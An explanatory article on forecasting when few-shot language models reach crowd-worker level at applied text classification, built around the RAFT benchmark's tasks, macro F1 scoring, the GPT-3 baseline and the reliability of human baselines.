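# Forecasting when few-shot language models reach human level at applied text classification

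## Few-shot text classification and what a forecast of human level must specify

Text classification means giving each text one label from a fixed list. Banks sort customers' messages by topic, lawyers mark contract clauses as fair or unfair, and researchers decide which papers belong in a literature review. Research assistants do much of this work, along with crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform. Since 2020, language models have been able to do some of it after seeing only a few dozen examples. People who pay for this work or build tools for it would like to know when a model will do it as well as the workers who do it now.

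Screening for a systematic review is a useful example. A systematic review collects the research on a question by a procedure set in advance. A researcher searches several databases for a few thousand titles and abstracts, labels 50 of them "include" or "exclude", and hands the rest to an assistant with a page of written criteria. Nearly everything the assistant reads is irrelevant. Borah, Brown and colleagues (2017) examined 195 published medical reviews in *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews*. The searches returned between 27 and 92,020 records, and the average review kept 2.94% of its records (the median was below 1%). The average project took 67 weeks.

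This rarity limits what the assistant can learn from 50 examples. If 3% of the papers are relevant and the researcher picks the 50 at random, the assistant sees one or two relevant papers on average, and about one time in five sees none. A person or a model then has to rely mostly on the written criteria.

### How a language model classifies

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and computes a probability for each way the text might continue. Byun and Stuhlmüller, in an essay for the OECD, give the example of "The dog chased the". GPT-3, which OpenAI released in June 2020, assigns a 12% probability to "cat" as the next word, 6% to "man", 5% to "car" and 4% to "ball". Training consists of making such predictions over an enormous body of web text. After each wrong prediction, the training procedure slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine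 its output, to make the correct continuation more likely next time. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters.

Classification is easy to pose as text continuation. The user writes a prompt, which is the text for the model to continue, containing the criteria, an abstract and then the word "Label:". The model's answer is whichever label, "include" or "exclude", it gives the higher probability.

In the few-shot version, the user also supplies a small number of labelled examples. There are two main ways to use them. With in-context learning, the user pastes the examples into the prompt above the abstract to be classified, and the model's parameters don't change. With few-shot fine-tuning, the user briefly resumes training on the examples, which changes some or all of the parameters, and the prompt no longer needs to contain the examples. Papers differ on whether "few-shot" covers both methods. *Language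 Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented GPT-3, used the term only for in-context learning, typically with 10 to 100 examples. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a benchmark of 11 applied classification tasks, used it for both.

Unlike fine-tuning, in-context learning needs no training run, and one unchanged model can switch between tasks immediately. But the model has to process the examples again for every new text. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, estimate that using *k* examples takes roughly *k* + 1 times as much computation as processing the text alone. With 50 examples, each abstract therefore takes about 51 times as much computation, unless the operator stores and reuses intermediate results. The examples must also fit within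 the model's input limit. In five reviews that Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026) used as test material in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, a typical title and abstract together had between 244 and 312 words. Fifty of those come to more than 12,000 words, but GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, enough for about half a dozen. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because the model processes the examples a few at a time during training. The limit is mostly no longer a problem for newer models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, from February 2025, which accepts over a million tokens.

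### Scoring a classifier

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 papers belong in the review, and a classifier rejects all 1,000. Its accuracy, the share of labels that are correct, is 97%, but it is useless because it finds none of the 30 papers.

Researchers therefore score each class separately. For a class *i*, precision is the share of the papers given label *i* that deserve it, and recall (also called sensitivity) is the share of the papers deserving label *i* that get it:

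$$P_i = \frac{\text{correctly labelled } i}{\text{all labelled } i}, \qquad R_i = \frac{\text{correctly labelled } i}{\text{all that are truly } i}$$

The F1 score combines them by the harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two numbers, and macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all *n* classes:

$$F1_i = \frac{2 P_i R_i}{P_i + R_i}, \qquad \text{macro } F1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F1_i$$

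For the classifier that rejects everything, "exclude" has a precision of 970/1,000 = 0.97 and a recall of 970/970 = 1, which gives an F1 of about 0.985. "Include" has a recall of 0/30 = 0 and a precision of 0/0, which by the usual convention counts as 0, so its F1 is also 0. The average of the two F1 scores is about 0.49, so failing on the rare class halves the score. The result was very similar on RAFT's systematic-review task, where always giving the most common label scored 0.493.

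Macro F1 is a common choice when some classes are much larger than others. *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025), which tested prompted language models on sorting software requirements, used it for that reason. It is still a compromise, and two more hypothetical screeners for the same 1,000 papers show where it fails.

| Screener | Relevant papers found, of 30 | Irrelevant papers let through | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
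|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 97.0% | 0.49 |
| Strict | 15 | 5 | 98.0% | 0.79 |
| Generous | 27 | 90 | 90.7% | 0.66 |

Accuracy ranks the generous screener last, below the one that does nothing. Macro F1 ranks it above the one that does nothing, but still below the strict screener, which misses half of the relevant papers. A review team would almost certainly want the generous one, because it misses only three relevant papers and leaves 117 papers to check by hand instead of 1,000. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* also puts recall first for screening in general, because wrongly excluding a relevant paper is worse than letting an irrelevant one through.

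Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that two formulas are both called macro F1. The first averages the F1 scores of the classes. The second averages precision over the classes, averages recall over the classes, and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The results can differ by as much as 0.5, and they can rank the same pair of classifiers in opposite orders. For the generous screener, the first formula gives 0.66 and the second gives 0.73. Opitz and Burst recommend the first because the second gives overly high scores to classifiers with a strong bias towards one kind of error.

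### Why Ought wanted to know

RAFT came largely out of Ought, a small machine-learning research organisation. Ought built and incubated Elicit, a research assistant for academics based on language models, which is now an independent public benefit corporation. According to *What Elicit looks like* (2022), Ought built Elicit because it saw good research as a bottleneck for many important decisions and thought language models could do the basic tasks of research, including search, extraction, summarisation and classification. Elicit chained these tasks together, so poor performance on one could spoil the final result.

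People were already using GPT-3 for classification. Ought's chief operating officer, who posts online as jungofthewon, described giving it a spreadsheet of organisations and having it mark each one as a non-profit, a government entity or a company. Systematic reviews were a larger potential use. In these reviews, two people typically screen between 1,000 and 10,000 titles and abstracts, narrow them to about 50, and read those in full. Ought hoped that GPT-3 could eventually replace both stages and be as good as two experts who had read every paper. Models that only matched human reviewers would still change the work because they are faster. According to *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, from June 2026, models could get through tens of thousands of abstracts within hours, while human reviewers need several months.

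A forecast date also mattered for planning. In *Elicit*, a progress report with a plan for 2022 and after, Ought wanted to find out, when a task resisted automation, whether the cause was too little data or too weak a model. Ought was confident that models would get stronger without its help, and meant to work on data and training methods itself. A forecast of when models will reach human level directly affects that choice, since a small team should not spend a year on a weakness that the next model will fix. In August 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, answering questions online as stuhlmueller, still called models "barely capable enough to be acceptable stand-ins for crowd workers", and said that this limited what Ought could learn from its experiments.

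### What a forecast has to fix

People can reasonably debate when language models will classify text as well as people do, but no later event could show an answer to be wrong, because the question doesn't specify the tasks, the score, the human standard, the permitted methods or the event that would settle it. The following question specifies all five, so anyone can check a forecaster's answer: on what date will an entry on the RAFT leaderboard first score above 0.735, the average macro F1 of crowd workers, using only the 50 labelled examples supplied for each task? The answer is a crossing date, the date on which a model's score first exceeds the chosen human score.

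jungofthewon has argued against making forecasting questions precise too readily. A loosely worded question lets people bring whatever beliefs they already hold, and much of the value of public predictions lies in the conversation that follows. Early precision can also rule out interpretations that would have turned out to matter. That seems right for a discussion, but a loose question is less useful to someone deciding whether to hire screeners next year, who needs to know exactly what the forecast date refers to.

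Small changes in wording can move that date considerably. When RAFT appeared in September 2021, crowd workers led GPT-3 by 0.11 on average, but GPT-3 was already ahead on three of the 11 tasks, including the systematic-review one. A forecast limited to those three tasks would have been about something that had already happened. The mix of texts within a task also matters. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (Opitz, 2024) shows that macro F1 changes with the proportions of the classes. With the same error rates, the generous screener from the table would score 0.90 instead of 0.66 if half the texts were relevant.

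The choice of score can matter as much. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, from April 2026, tested 515 prompts with open models on four published reviews. Average recall was 83.6%, accuracy 61.1%, F1 27.6% and precision 18.5%. These results would settle the question of when models reach "80%" at screening if the score were recall, but not if it were accuracy, F1 or precision.

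The human baseline of 0.735 comes from non-specialist crowd workers, although the tasks included legal and medical text. Alex and colleagues expected an expert baseline to be harder to beat. Employers care about human assistant level, the performance of whoever would otherwise do the work. For sorting legal rulings, that is someone with legal training, so a model can outperform the crowd workers and still be the worse choice for the job.

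When a forecasting question resolves can depend on which methods it permits. In May 2022, Liu and colleagues used few-shot fine-tuning to score 0.758 on RAFT, the first reported score above the crowd workers'. GPT-3 with in-context learning had scored 0.627. A question that allowed any few-shot method would therefore have resolved that month, while one restricted to in-context learning, which is what Brown and colleagues meant by "few-shot", would have stayed open. (Liu and colleagues labelled these figures "accuracy", but RAFT's score is F1, and such errors can cause disputes over resolution.) The rules must also cover labelled data used during development. A developer who tries twenty prompts and keeps the one that does best on several hundred extra labelled texts has used far more than 50 examples. The true few-shot setting allows no labelled data beyond the few examples, even for choosing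 prompts or settings.

Finally, a forecast must specify the event that would settle it. A leaderboard entry is easy to verify, but it does not show that a review team would let a model do the screening. Looareesuwan and colleagues, writing more than four years after the first score above RAFT's human baseline, tested models as an aid to the second human reviewer and explicitly did not propose a fully automated process. A forecast of mid-2022 would have been right for the leaderboard but years too early for the disappearance of the human screener.

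## How the RAFT benchmark imitates applied classification work

A leaderboard score can only help someone who hires screeners if its tasks resemble screening. Alex and colleagues thought the few-shot benchmarks of 2021 bore little resemblance to such work. Researchers had designed them to find weaknesses in models or to study particular abilities, and some of the best known contained mainly short texts. Naming the classes 0 and 1 instead of, say, "about literature" and "about movies" could make models look worse than they were, because it withheld a clue that any real user would supply. Models could also look better than they were if developers tuned their settings on many more labelled texts than the few the test supposedly allowed. In RAFT, Alex and colleagues tried to avoid both errors by copying the conditions under which a researcher gives an assistant a pile of texts to classify.

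### Choosing the tasks

Alex and colleagues chose RAFT's datasets by four criteria. The data had to occur naturally, which ruled out texts generated to test language models. The labels had to be valuable in themselves, meaning that someone would want to hand the labelling to assistants or crowd workers if it were fast and cheap enough. The mix of classes had to be realistic, so they kept datasets in which one label was rare. Finally, they excluded datasets whose answers a simple web search would reveal. They rejected LIAR, a set of statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated for truthfulness, because anyone could get 100% by searching PolitiFact.

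To find datasets, the RAFT team published a request for collaborators, approached people who used Elicit for classification, and searched two online catalogues. They ended up with 11 tasks and reduced any test set of more than 5,000 texts to a random sample of 5,000.

| Task | What the labeller decides | Classes | Test texts | Special difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE Corpus V2 | Does a sentence from a medical case report concern an adverse drug effect? | 2 | 5,000 | Medical knowledge |
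| Banking77 | What is a bank customer asking about? | 77 | 5,000 | Number of classes |
| NeurIPS impact statement risks | Does a machine-learning paper's impact statement mention a harmful application? | 2 | 150 | Long texts |
| OneStopEnglish | Is a news article written for elementary, intermediate or advanced learners of English? | 3 | 516 | Long texts |
| Overruling | Does a sentence from a legal text overrule an earlier decision? | 2 | 2,350 | Legal knowledge |
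| Semiconductor org types | Is an organisation a university, a company or a research institute? | 3 | 449 | None listed |
| Systematic review inclusion | Does a paper pass screening for a review on charitable giving? | 2 | 2,243 | Long texts, detailed instructions |
| TAI safety research | Is a work about the safety of transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution)? | 2 | 1,639 | Long texts, specialist knowledge, detailed instructions |
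| Terms of Service | Is a contract clause potentially unfair to consumers? | 2 | 5,000 | Legal knowledge, detailed instructions |
| TweetEval Hate | Does a tweet contain hate speech against immigrants or women? | 2 | 2,966 | Detailed instructions |
| Twitter complaints | Does a tweet contain a complaint? | 2 | 3,399 | None listed |

Three of these tasks were clearly work that somebody needed done. According to Ought's *Dataset Card for RAFT*, the datasets of impact statements, semiconductor organisations and AI safety papers came from collaborators who had already used Elicit to analyse them. For example, a Berlin think tank wanted to know how much of the research at three semiconductor conferences came from companies and how much from universities.

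The other tasks came from existing datasets, and some fit the criteria less well. The tweets in the hate-speech task are real, but they come from TweetEval, which other researchers had built to compare language models. Even the semiconductor data differs from what the think tank would have faced, because its staff deleted every organisation whose name contained "universit", reasoning that any language model could classify those. The deletion makes the task harder than the original job and probably makes universities rarer in it, so a model's score understates how much of the original list it could have labelled correctly.

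### Rules copied from working practice

RAFT provides 50 labelled examples per task, however many classes the task has. In Ought's experience with Elicit, people with a few thousand texts to classify were willing to label about 50. Alex and colleagues drew the examples at random because people can't easily pick a set balanced across classes from unlabelled texts.

RAFT uses the true few-shot setting, so it has no validation set (additional labelled data for comparing prompts and settings). This imitates applied work, where a researcher who labelled several hundred more texts by hand would already have done a good part of the job.

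Written instructions make up for some of the missing data, as they do for a new assistant. Each task comes with the instructions that Alex and colleagues gave to human labellers. The Banking77 instructions are two sentences long, while those for Terms of Service cover eight kinds of clause and include rules such as treating any clause that lets the company change the terms unilaterally as potentially unfair. Alex and colleagues took the wording from earlier publications where they could and consulted the datasets' creators about the new tasks. They also named every class in ordinary words instead of "0" and "1", as a person would when giving the work to an assistant.

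RAFT allows developers to train a model on other datasets first. They may also train it on the unlabelled test texts, because someone with a real classification task has all the texts from the start. Systems may search the web, as a human assistant would. Ideally, Alex and colleagues would have allowed only information from before each dataset needed labelling, but they had no feasible way to enforce that limit.

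The benchmark's organisers withheld the test labels. This matches real work, where nobody has the correct labels in advance, and it keeps developers from tuning their systems to the answers. Developers uploaded only their predicted labels, and an automatic system calculated the scores. Ought's *RAFT Submission Template* scheduled scoring for every Sunday at 12:00 UTC and limited submissions to one a week, so that a developer couldn't upload dozens of variants and keep the one that happened to score best. Because developers submitted only labels, they could enter any system, including one they couldn't share, but the organisers had no direct way to check how a system had produced its labels or whether its developer had used no more than 50 examples.

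### The GPT-3 baseline step by step

Alex and colleagues ran GPT-3 on all 11 tasks with in-context learning, as a baseline for later systems. Each prompt contained the task's instructions and the possible labels, then some of the labelled examples, then the text to classify.

They picked the examples separately for each text. A search tool from OpenAI, running on a smaller model called ada, ranked the 50 labelled examples by similarity to the new text, and the most similar ones went into the prompt. The code and sample prompts in Ought's *raft baselines* (2021) show that the closest match went directly above the text to classify. In the Banking77 sample, the customer's question "where did my funds come from?" follows an example that asks how to tell the source of one's available funds, labelled "verify_source_of_funds".

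Everything had to fit into 2,048 tokens. Alex and colleagues first dropped fields that were unlikely to help, such as authors' names and web addresses, and put the most informative fields first so that any cut would fall on the least useful text. If *T* is the limit of 2,048 tokens, *I* the length of the instructions and *S* the length of the separators between examples, the space left for texts is

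$$E = T - I - S$$

The text to classify could take up to a quarter of *E*, and the *N* examples shared the rest equally:

$$\text{tokens per example} = \frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{E}{N}$$

Suppose the instructions and separators take 48 tokens, which leaves 2,000. The text to classify gets up to 500 of these, and the examples split the other 1,500. Five examples would get 300 tokens each, but 50 would get only 30 each, about the length of a long sentence. In Ought's code, the examples also get any of the 500 tokens that the text doesn't need. A user therefore had to choose between a few nearly complete examples and many fragments.

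To classify a text with GPT-3, Alex and colleagues found the probability of each label's first token among the model's 100 most likely next tokens, then rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1. For example, if a paper's probabilities were 0.30 for "included" and 0.10 for "not" (the start of "not included"), the rescaled probabilities would be 75% and 25%. This method fails when several labels begin with the same token, as "card_arrival" and "card_linking" do, so for Banking77 they put a number in front of each label.

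### Tuning on 50 examples

With no validation set, Alex and colleagues used leave-one-out cross-validation to make the remaining choices, such as how many examples to use. For every setting they tested, they classified each of the 50 labelled texts using examples drawn from the other 49, then calculated an F1 score to compare with the scores for other settings.

Replacing a generic prompt that only listed the possible labels with the task's own instructions raised the average F1 from 0.551 to 0.593. Choosing examples similar to the text being classified, instead of random ones, raised it further to 0.622. Both gains were very uneven across tasks. More than half of the benefit from instructions came from Terms of Service, where the score rose from 0.438 to 0.691, while scores on adverse drug effects and Twitter complaints each fell by about 0.05. Similar examples added more than 0.2 on both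 OneStopEnglish and AI safety papers, but the average across the other nine tasks fell slightly. Each average is based on 550 texts, so chance may account for part of the differences.

The number of examples made little difference to the average score, which was 0.611 with five examples, 0.593 with ten, 0.617 with 25 and 0.598 with 49. Choosing the best number for each task separately, as Alex and colleagues did, mattered more. On OneStopEnglish, the score was 0.528 with five examples and 0.394 with 49.

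RAFT's creators acknowledged that tuning on only 50 examples is unreliable. On Terms of Service, GPT-3 scored 0.789 in tuning with five examples in the prompt but only 0.574 on the test set. About one clause in nine is potentially unfair in that task, so the tuning score probably depended on five or six unfair clauses. The problem was worse for systematic review inclusion. Always answering "not included" scores 0.495 if exactly one of 50 papers is relevant, and that figure recurs throughout the task's tuning results, which implies that the 50 examples contained a single relevant paper. When that paper was set aside for testing, the prompt could not include a relevant paper. The tuning could therefore hardly show which settings would help GPT-3 find relevant papers, which is the purpose of screening.

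Alex and colleagues also reported that they had mistakenly used 50 examples in the final prompts for hate speech, although 25 had scored higher in tuning (0.778, against 0.718 with 49). If that difference had carried over to the test set, it would have raised GPT-3's overall average by only about 0.005.

Running GPT-3 on the test sets cost about $2,600, or roughly nine cents a text.

### How the automatic baselines scored

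For comparison, Alex and colleagues ran two smaller language models, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters and GPT-2 with 1.6 billion, and an older method called AdaBoost. AdaBoost has no prior training on language. It counts the words and short phrases in the 50 examples and combines 100 small decision trees that vote on the label. The researchers also tested GPT-3 and another model, BART, "zero-shot", meaning without labelled examples. BART had already learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

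| Classifier | Average F1, all 11 tasks | Banking77 | OneStopEnglish | Systematic review inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.627 | 0.299 | 0.431 | 0.516 |
| AdaBoost | 0.514 | 0.023 | 0.475 | 0.506 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.481 | 0.149 | 0.343 | 0.493 |
| GPT-2 | 0.458 | 0.121 | 0.245 | 0.492 |
| BART, zero-shot | 0.382 | 0.332 | 0.360 | 0.026 |
| Always the commonest label | 0.331 | 0.000 | 0.164 | 0.493 |
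| GPT-3, zero-shot | 0.292 | 0.000 | 0.323 | 0.027 |

AdaBoost's second place suggests that a model can do well on some of these tasks by counting words. AdaBoost scored 0.838 on Overruling, where many of the overruling sentences contain the word "overrule" or "overruled". The comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-Neo and GPT-2, because Alex and colleagues gave them the same number of examples as GPT-3 without tuning that number for either model. They suggested that fewer, longer examples might have worked better.

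Without examples, GPT-3 did worse than a program that always gives the most common label. Its scores on two tasks suggest why. It scored 0.027 on systematic review inclusion and 0.163 on adverse drug effects, exactly what a classifier would score by marking every paper "included" and every sentence "ADE-related". GPT-3 very likely gave almost every text on these tasks the rarer label, even though the prompt contained the instructions. The examples may have helped partly by showing that most texts don't belong in the rare class.

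The GPT-3 baseline's score of 0.627 was also a low estimate of what was possible in September 2021, because the rules allowed fine-tuning, web searches and training on the unlabelled texts, and the baseline used none of them. Alex and colleagues expected fine-tuning to do better than in-context learning, and systems that searched the web to do better than those that didn't. They still thought that passing the crowd workers would take substantial advances in models. A forecaster who started from 0.627 and considered only future models would have missed the gains available from better methods. Instructions and similar examples had together added about 0.07 during tuning, and GPT-3 trailed the crowd workers by only 0.11.

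### Banking queries and long texts

GPT-3 was furthest behind the crowd workers on Banking77, by 0.31. Fifty examples can't cover 77 classes, so at least 27 classes have no example. If the classes were equally common, a random draw of 50 would miss about 40 of them. The prompt included even fewer examples, because it had to list all 77 label names, which took up much of the space, and ten examples had done best in tuning. Ought's sample prompt for this task has ten examples that cover only nine of the labels. For the other 68, GPT-3 had only the label names, such as "card_arrival" and "card_delivery_estimate", which even a careful reader could confuse.

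BART scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on these queries, 0.332 to 0.299, without any examples. BART is a much smaller model, so size alone can't explain GPT-3's low score. BART's method probably suits a long list of labels better because it can compare a query with each label name in turn, while GPT-3 had to pick a number from a list of 77.

The baseline used shortened versions of long texts. Only one or two complete OneStopEnglish articles, for example, would have fitted into a prompt with the text to classify. One article in Ought's sample prompt for this task stops in the middle of a sentence. GPT-3 scored 0.431 on the task, below AdaBoost, which could count the words of whole articles. Shortening a text can also remove the reason for its label. In the sample prompt for impact statements, one shortened statement is labeled "mentions a harmful application", but the remaining text describes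 no clear harmful application.

Text length doesn't fully explain GPT-3's poor results on impact statements and news articles. GPT-3 scored above the crowd workers on systematic review inclusion and AI safety research, which also have long texts. Alex and colleagues said only that the input limit may have contributed to the poor results. The title and opening of an abstract often show what a paper is about, so losing the end may matter less in screening than when one sentence near the end of an impact statement decides the label.

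### Limits of the benchmark

RAFT is entirely in English, which leaves out much of the classification work that companies and governments do. The selection of tasks was also subjective, and Alex and colleagues noted that the organisations they worked with were disproportionately in technology and policy. The tasks reflect this, with two of the 11 about AI research and a third about the semiconductor industry. An average score on RAFT covers the tasks that Ought's contacts and existing datasets happened to supply, and nobody knows how closely these match the classification work that people pay for.

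RAFT scores every task by macro F1, although Alex and colleagues acknowledged that an ideal measure would reflect which errors each user most wants to avoid. The overall score is the unweighted average of the 11 task scores, so the task with 150 impact statements counts as much as the one with 5,000 contract clauses. A system could raise its overall score by classifying tweets better without getting better at finding papers for a review.

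RAFT withholds its test labels, but those for nine of the 11 tasks are publicly available because the datasets existed before RAFT. Only the impact statements and the semiconductor organisations have unpublished labels, and they account for 599 of the 28,712 test texts, about 2%. Alex and colleagues discouraged people from looking for the other labels and pointed out that finding them takes some effort. But this is hard to reconcile with the rule that lets systems search the web, and with the decision to drop LIAR because its answers were online. Some of the answers may also have been in later models' training data.

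The leaderboard has since stopped working. Ought last updated it on 26 November 2023, and the user zhiminy reported in *The leaderboard is broken* (2024) that it was out of order by July of that year. According to a notice in the leaderboard's code, RAFT is under maintenance and closed to submissions. Anyone can still download the texts and run a new model on them. But without the official scoring, developers have to find the public labels themselves, and they can't calculate a score for the two tasks with unpublished labels.

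## What counts as human level

RAFT's human baseline of 0.735 depends on who labelled the texts, how long they had for each one and how Alex and colleagues combined their answers.

### The crowd workers and their instructions

Alex and colleagues recruited workers through Surge, a crowdsourcing platform, and adapted a procedure from SuperGLUE, an earlier benchmark of language understanding. Ten of the 11 tasks had two rounds. In the qualifying round, workers saw 30 of the 50 labelled examples and labelled the other 20. Those who labelled at least ten and reached the median accuracy could go on to the main round, where five workers labelled each of 100 randomly chosen test texts. The most common answer became the crowd's label, with ties broken at random.

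The qualifying round was a rough filter. Someone who is right 80% of the time has about a one in ten chance of getting ten out of ten, and roughly the same chance of getting six or fewer. For the systematic review inclusion task, Alex and colleagues skipped this round because so few papers were relevant, and collected labels for 200 papers instead of 100. A worker could have qualified by excluding every paper, since probably only one of the 50 examples was relevant.

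In the main round, the workers had the same 50 examples, class names and instructions that developers could give to a model. They could search the web. If the examples seemed to conflict with the instructions, they were to follow the examples.

The workers did not have much time for each label. Alex and colleagues spent $2,030 on their pay and conservatively estimated the rate at $15 an hour, which implies at most 135 hours of work. The main round alone needed 6,000 labels, so the average label took no more than about 80 seconds. Some of the texts were whole news articles, and the instructions for the AI safety research task run to several hundred words.

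### Scores by task

| Task | Crowd workers | GPT-3 | Crowd's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 0.607 | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| OneStopEnglish | 0.646 | 0.431 | 0.215 |
| TweetEval Hate | 0.722 | 0.526 | 0.196 |
| NeurIPS impact statement risks | 0.857 | 0.679 | 0.178 |
| ADE Corpus V2 | 0.830 | 0.686 | 0.144 |
| Semiconductor org types | 0.908 | 0.769 | 0.139 |
| Twitter complaints | 0.897 | 0.821 | 0.076 |
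| Terms of Service | 0.627 | 0.574 | 0.053 |
| Overruling | 0.917 | 0.937 | −0.020 |
| TAI safety research | 0.609 | 0.656 | −0.047 |
| Systematic review inclusion | 0.468 | 0.516 | −0.048 |
| Average | 0.735 | 0.627 | 0.108 |

On systematic review inclusion, the crowd workers scored 0.468, below the 0.493 that a program gets by always answering "not included". They may still have been useful screeners. Judging by that 0.493, just under 3% of the papers were relevant, so the sample of 200 probably contained five or six. With five, a crowd that missed them all and made 24 mistakes in total would score 0.468, but so would a crowd that found four and wrongly included 59 irrelevant papers. A review team might find the second crowd useful. Because such different results can produce the same score, GPT-3's higher score on this task is weak evidence that it was the better screener.

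Four of the tasks need specialist knowledge, and the crowd workers clearly beat GPT-3 on only one of them, adverse drug effects, perhaps because a layperson can often recognise a side effect from its description. The AI safety task is much harder for an outsider. Its instructions exclude any paper that would probably have been written even without concern about transformative AI, so the labeller has to guess at motives. Jess Riedel, who built the database behind the task with Angelica Deibel, called the criteria subjective and said the two of them had undoubtedly made mistakes in applying them. A crowd worker with 80 seconds and a search engine has little chance of reproducing their judgement.

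The crowd did much better on impact statements (0.857) and semiconductor organisations (0.908). For both tasks, the labels treated as correct came from a majority vote of three contractors Ought had paid, so these scores measure how well one group of paid labellers agrees with another.

Alex and colleagues wanted the human baseline to show how well people would label each dataset if no automated system existed. They invited others to collect stronger baselines, because crowd workers can't show this for tasks that an employer would give to specialists. The crowd's scores aren't enough to work out how much later the crossing date would have been with an expert baseline.

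### Sampling error

A score based on 100 texts depends partly on which texts happened to be in the sample. If the crowd's label is right with probability *p* on each of *n* texts, the standard error of its accuracy (the typical size of the chance error) is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100}} \approx 0.036$$

for an accuracy of 85%. Errors on separate tasks partly cancel out, so the standard error of an average over 11 such tasks is 0.036/√11, or about 0.01.

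Macro F1 is noisier when one class is rare. A sample of 100 clauses from Terms of Service contains about 11 potentially unfair ones. Suppose the crowd catches four of these and wrongly flags nine fair clauses. Its accuracy is 84% and its macro F1 is 0.62, close to the crowd's actual score. The standard error is still about 0.04 for accuracy, but it is about 0.07 for macro F1, because half of that score depends on a handful of clauses.

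The true standard error of the 0.735 baseline is therefore probably between 0.01 and 0.02. The same procedure on a fresh sample of texts could plausibly have given a baseline anywhere from 0.70 to 0.77, which includes the score of 0.758 with which Liu and colleagues first passed it. GPT-3's leads on three tasks, all below 0.05, could also be due to chance. These estimates leave out chance variation in which workers took part. If a few people labelled most of the texts in a task, their misunderstandings would affect many labels.

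Models were scored on the full test sets, so on the largest tasks the crowd labelled only 2% of the texts that a model did. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) found the same mismatch on almost every SuperGLUE task and called it the most glaring problem with claims that models had outperformed people there. An easy remedy is to score the model on the crowd's 100 texts as well, so that if those texts are unusually hard, they are hard for both.

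### Which people to compare with

RAFT's baseline is higher than one typical crowd worker would score, because a majority vote among five workers removes mistakes that only one or two of them make. If each worker is right 70% of the time on a two-way choice, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. The real gain is usually smaller because people tend to misjudge the same texts. Voting can also make results worse on a rare class. If each worker recognises a relevant paper only 40% of the time, again independently, the majority recognises it only 32% of the time.

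Benchmarks differ in what they count as human level, sometimes even between tasks in the same benchmark. Tedeschi and colleagues report that the human score of 80% on one SuperGLUE task is an average over individuals, while the 93.6% on another comes from a vote of five people. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and low pay may have lowered some of the human scores. Many benchmarks have no human score. Only 49 of the 101 image-and-text benchmarks audited in *HumanVQA* (2026) reported a human baseline, and only one of those 49 stated a time limit for the people tested.

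A trained assistant is the closest match to human assistant level, but measuring one takes more work because it requires labels more reliable than the assistant's own. *amc* (2025), which describes a system for sorting astronomy papers by the telescope they used, suggests having several reviewers agree on labels for about 100 papers, then using those labels to score both the model and the people who normally do the sorting. Developers often wrongly assume that these people make no mistakes, and measuring their error rate gives the model a realistic target.

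A single expert is a better standard for legal or medical texts, but the reference labels usually come from experts too, and experts disagree. If two experts are each right 95% of the time and make mistakes independently, they will agree on about 90% of binary questions. An expert scored against a colleague's labels will therefore appear to be wrong about twice as often as she is. The rate of agreement between experts is also a useful standard, because a model that agrees with each expert as often as they agree with each other is hard to tell apart from a third expert.

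### The noise ceiling

Mistakes in the reference labels also limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. If 95% of the labels are right, a model that never makes a mistake gets 95%. A model can score higher only by reproducing the labellers' mistakes. Above this noise ceiling, score differences between models, or between models and people, no longer show which is better at the task.

A ceiling can be estimated by checking a sample of the labels. *TamilEOT* (2026), which presents a dataset for detecting when a telephone speaker has finished talking, gives a worked example. Each label rested on two sources of evidence. A listener's check of 197 clips suggested that labels were right 99.3% of the time where the sources agreed, which was 62.3% of the test set, and 93.5% of the time where they didn't. The ceiling is the weighted average:

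$$0.623 \times 0.993 + 0.377 \times 0.935 \approx 0.971$$

The best model scored 86.1%, so label errors were not yet limiting its score. Three of the listener's 197 verdicts in the check were also wrong.

When one class is rare, a few wrong reference labels can greatly reduce the macro F1 of even a perfect classifier. Suppose 30 of 1,000 papers are relevant, and the reference labels wrongly exclude three of those 30 and wrongly include ten of the other 970. The labels are 98.7% accurate, but a perfect screener gets an F1 of only 0.81 on the "include" class and a macro F1 of 0.90.

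RAFT came without an estimate of its ceiling, but it probably has the usual kinds of label error. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found three recurring causes of bad labels: construction rules that reward the wrong answer, mistakes inherited from an older dataset, and questions with no single best answer. RAFT took most of its labels from older datasets, and its documentation describes the labels for impact statements as subjective. If the ceiling on some tasks is only slightly above the crowd's score, a model that passes the crowd on those tasks has little room to improve its score.

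### Matching a score and matching a person

A model can match people's scores without being equivalent to a person. Suppose people are evenly split on whether a tweet is a complaint. Each has reasons for reading it one way, and with more context they might all agree. The score doesn't reflect those reasons, so a model that picks either plausible label at random does as well on such tweets as a careful reader.

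A low human score makes this problem worse. When the crowd gets 0.609 on AI safety papers, a model's score of 0.65 is mainly evidence that the crowd was unreliable, and no one who cared about the result would have relied on that crowd. Human assistants on a real project also know what the labels are for. They can ask about a borderline case, apply the answer to later papers, and explain their decisions. Crowd workers on a benchmark have none of this context, so their scores understate what people can do at work.

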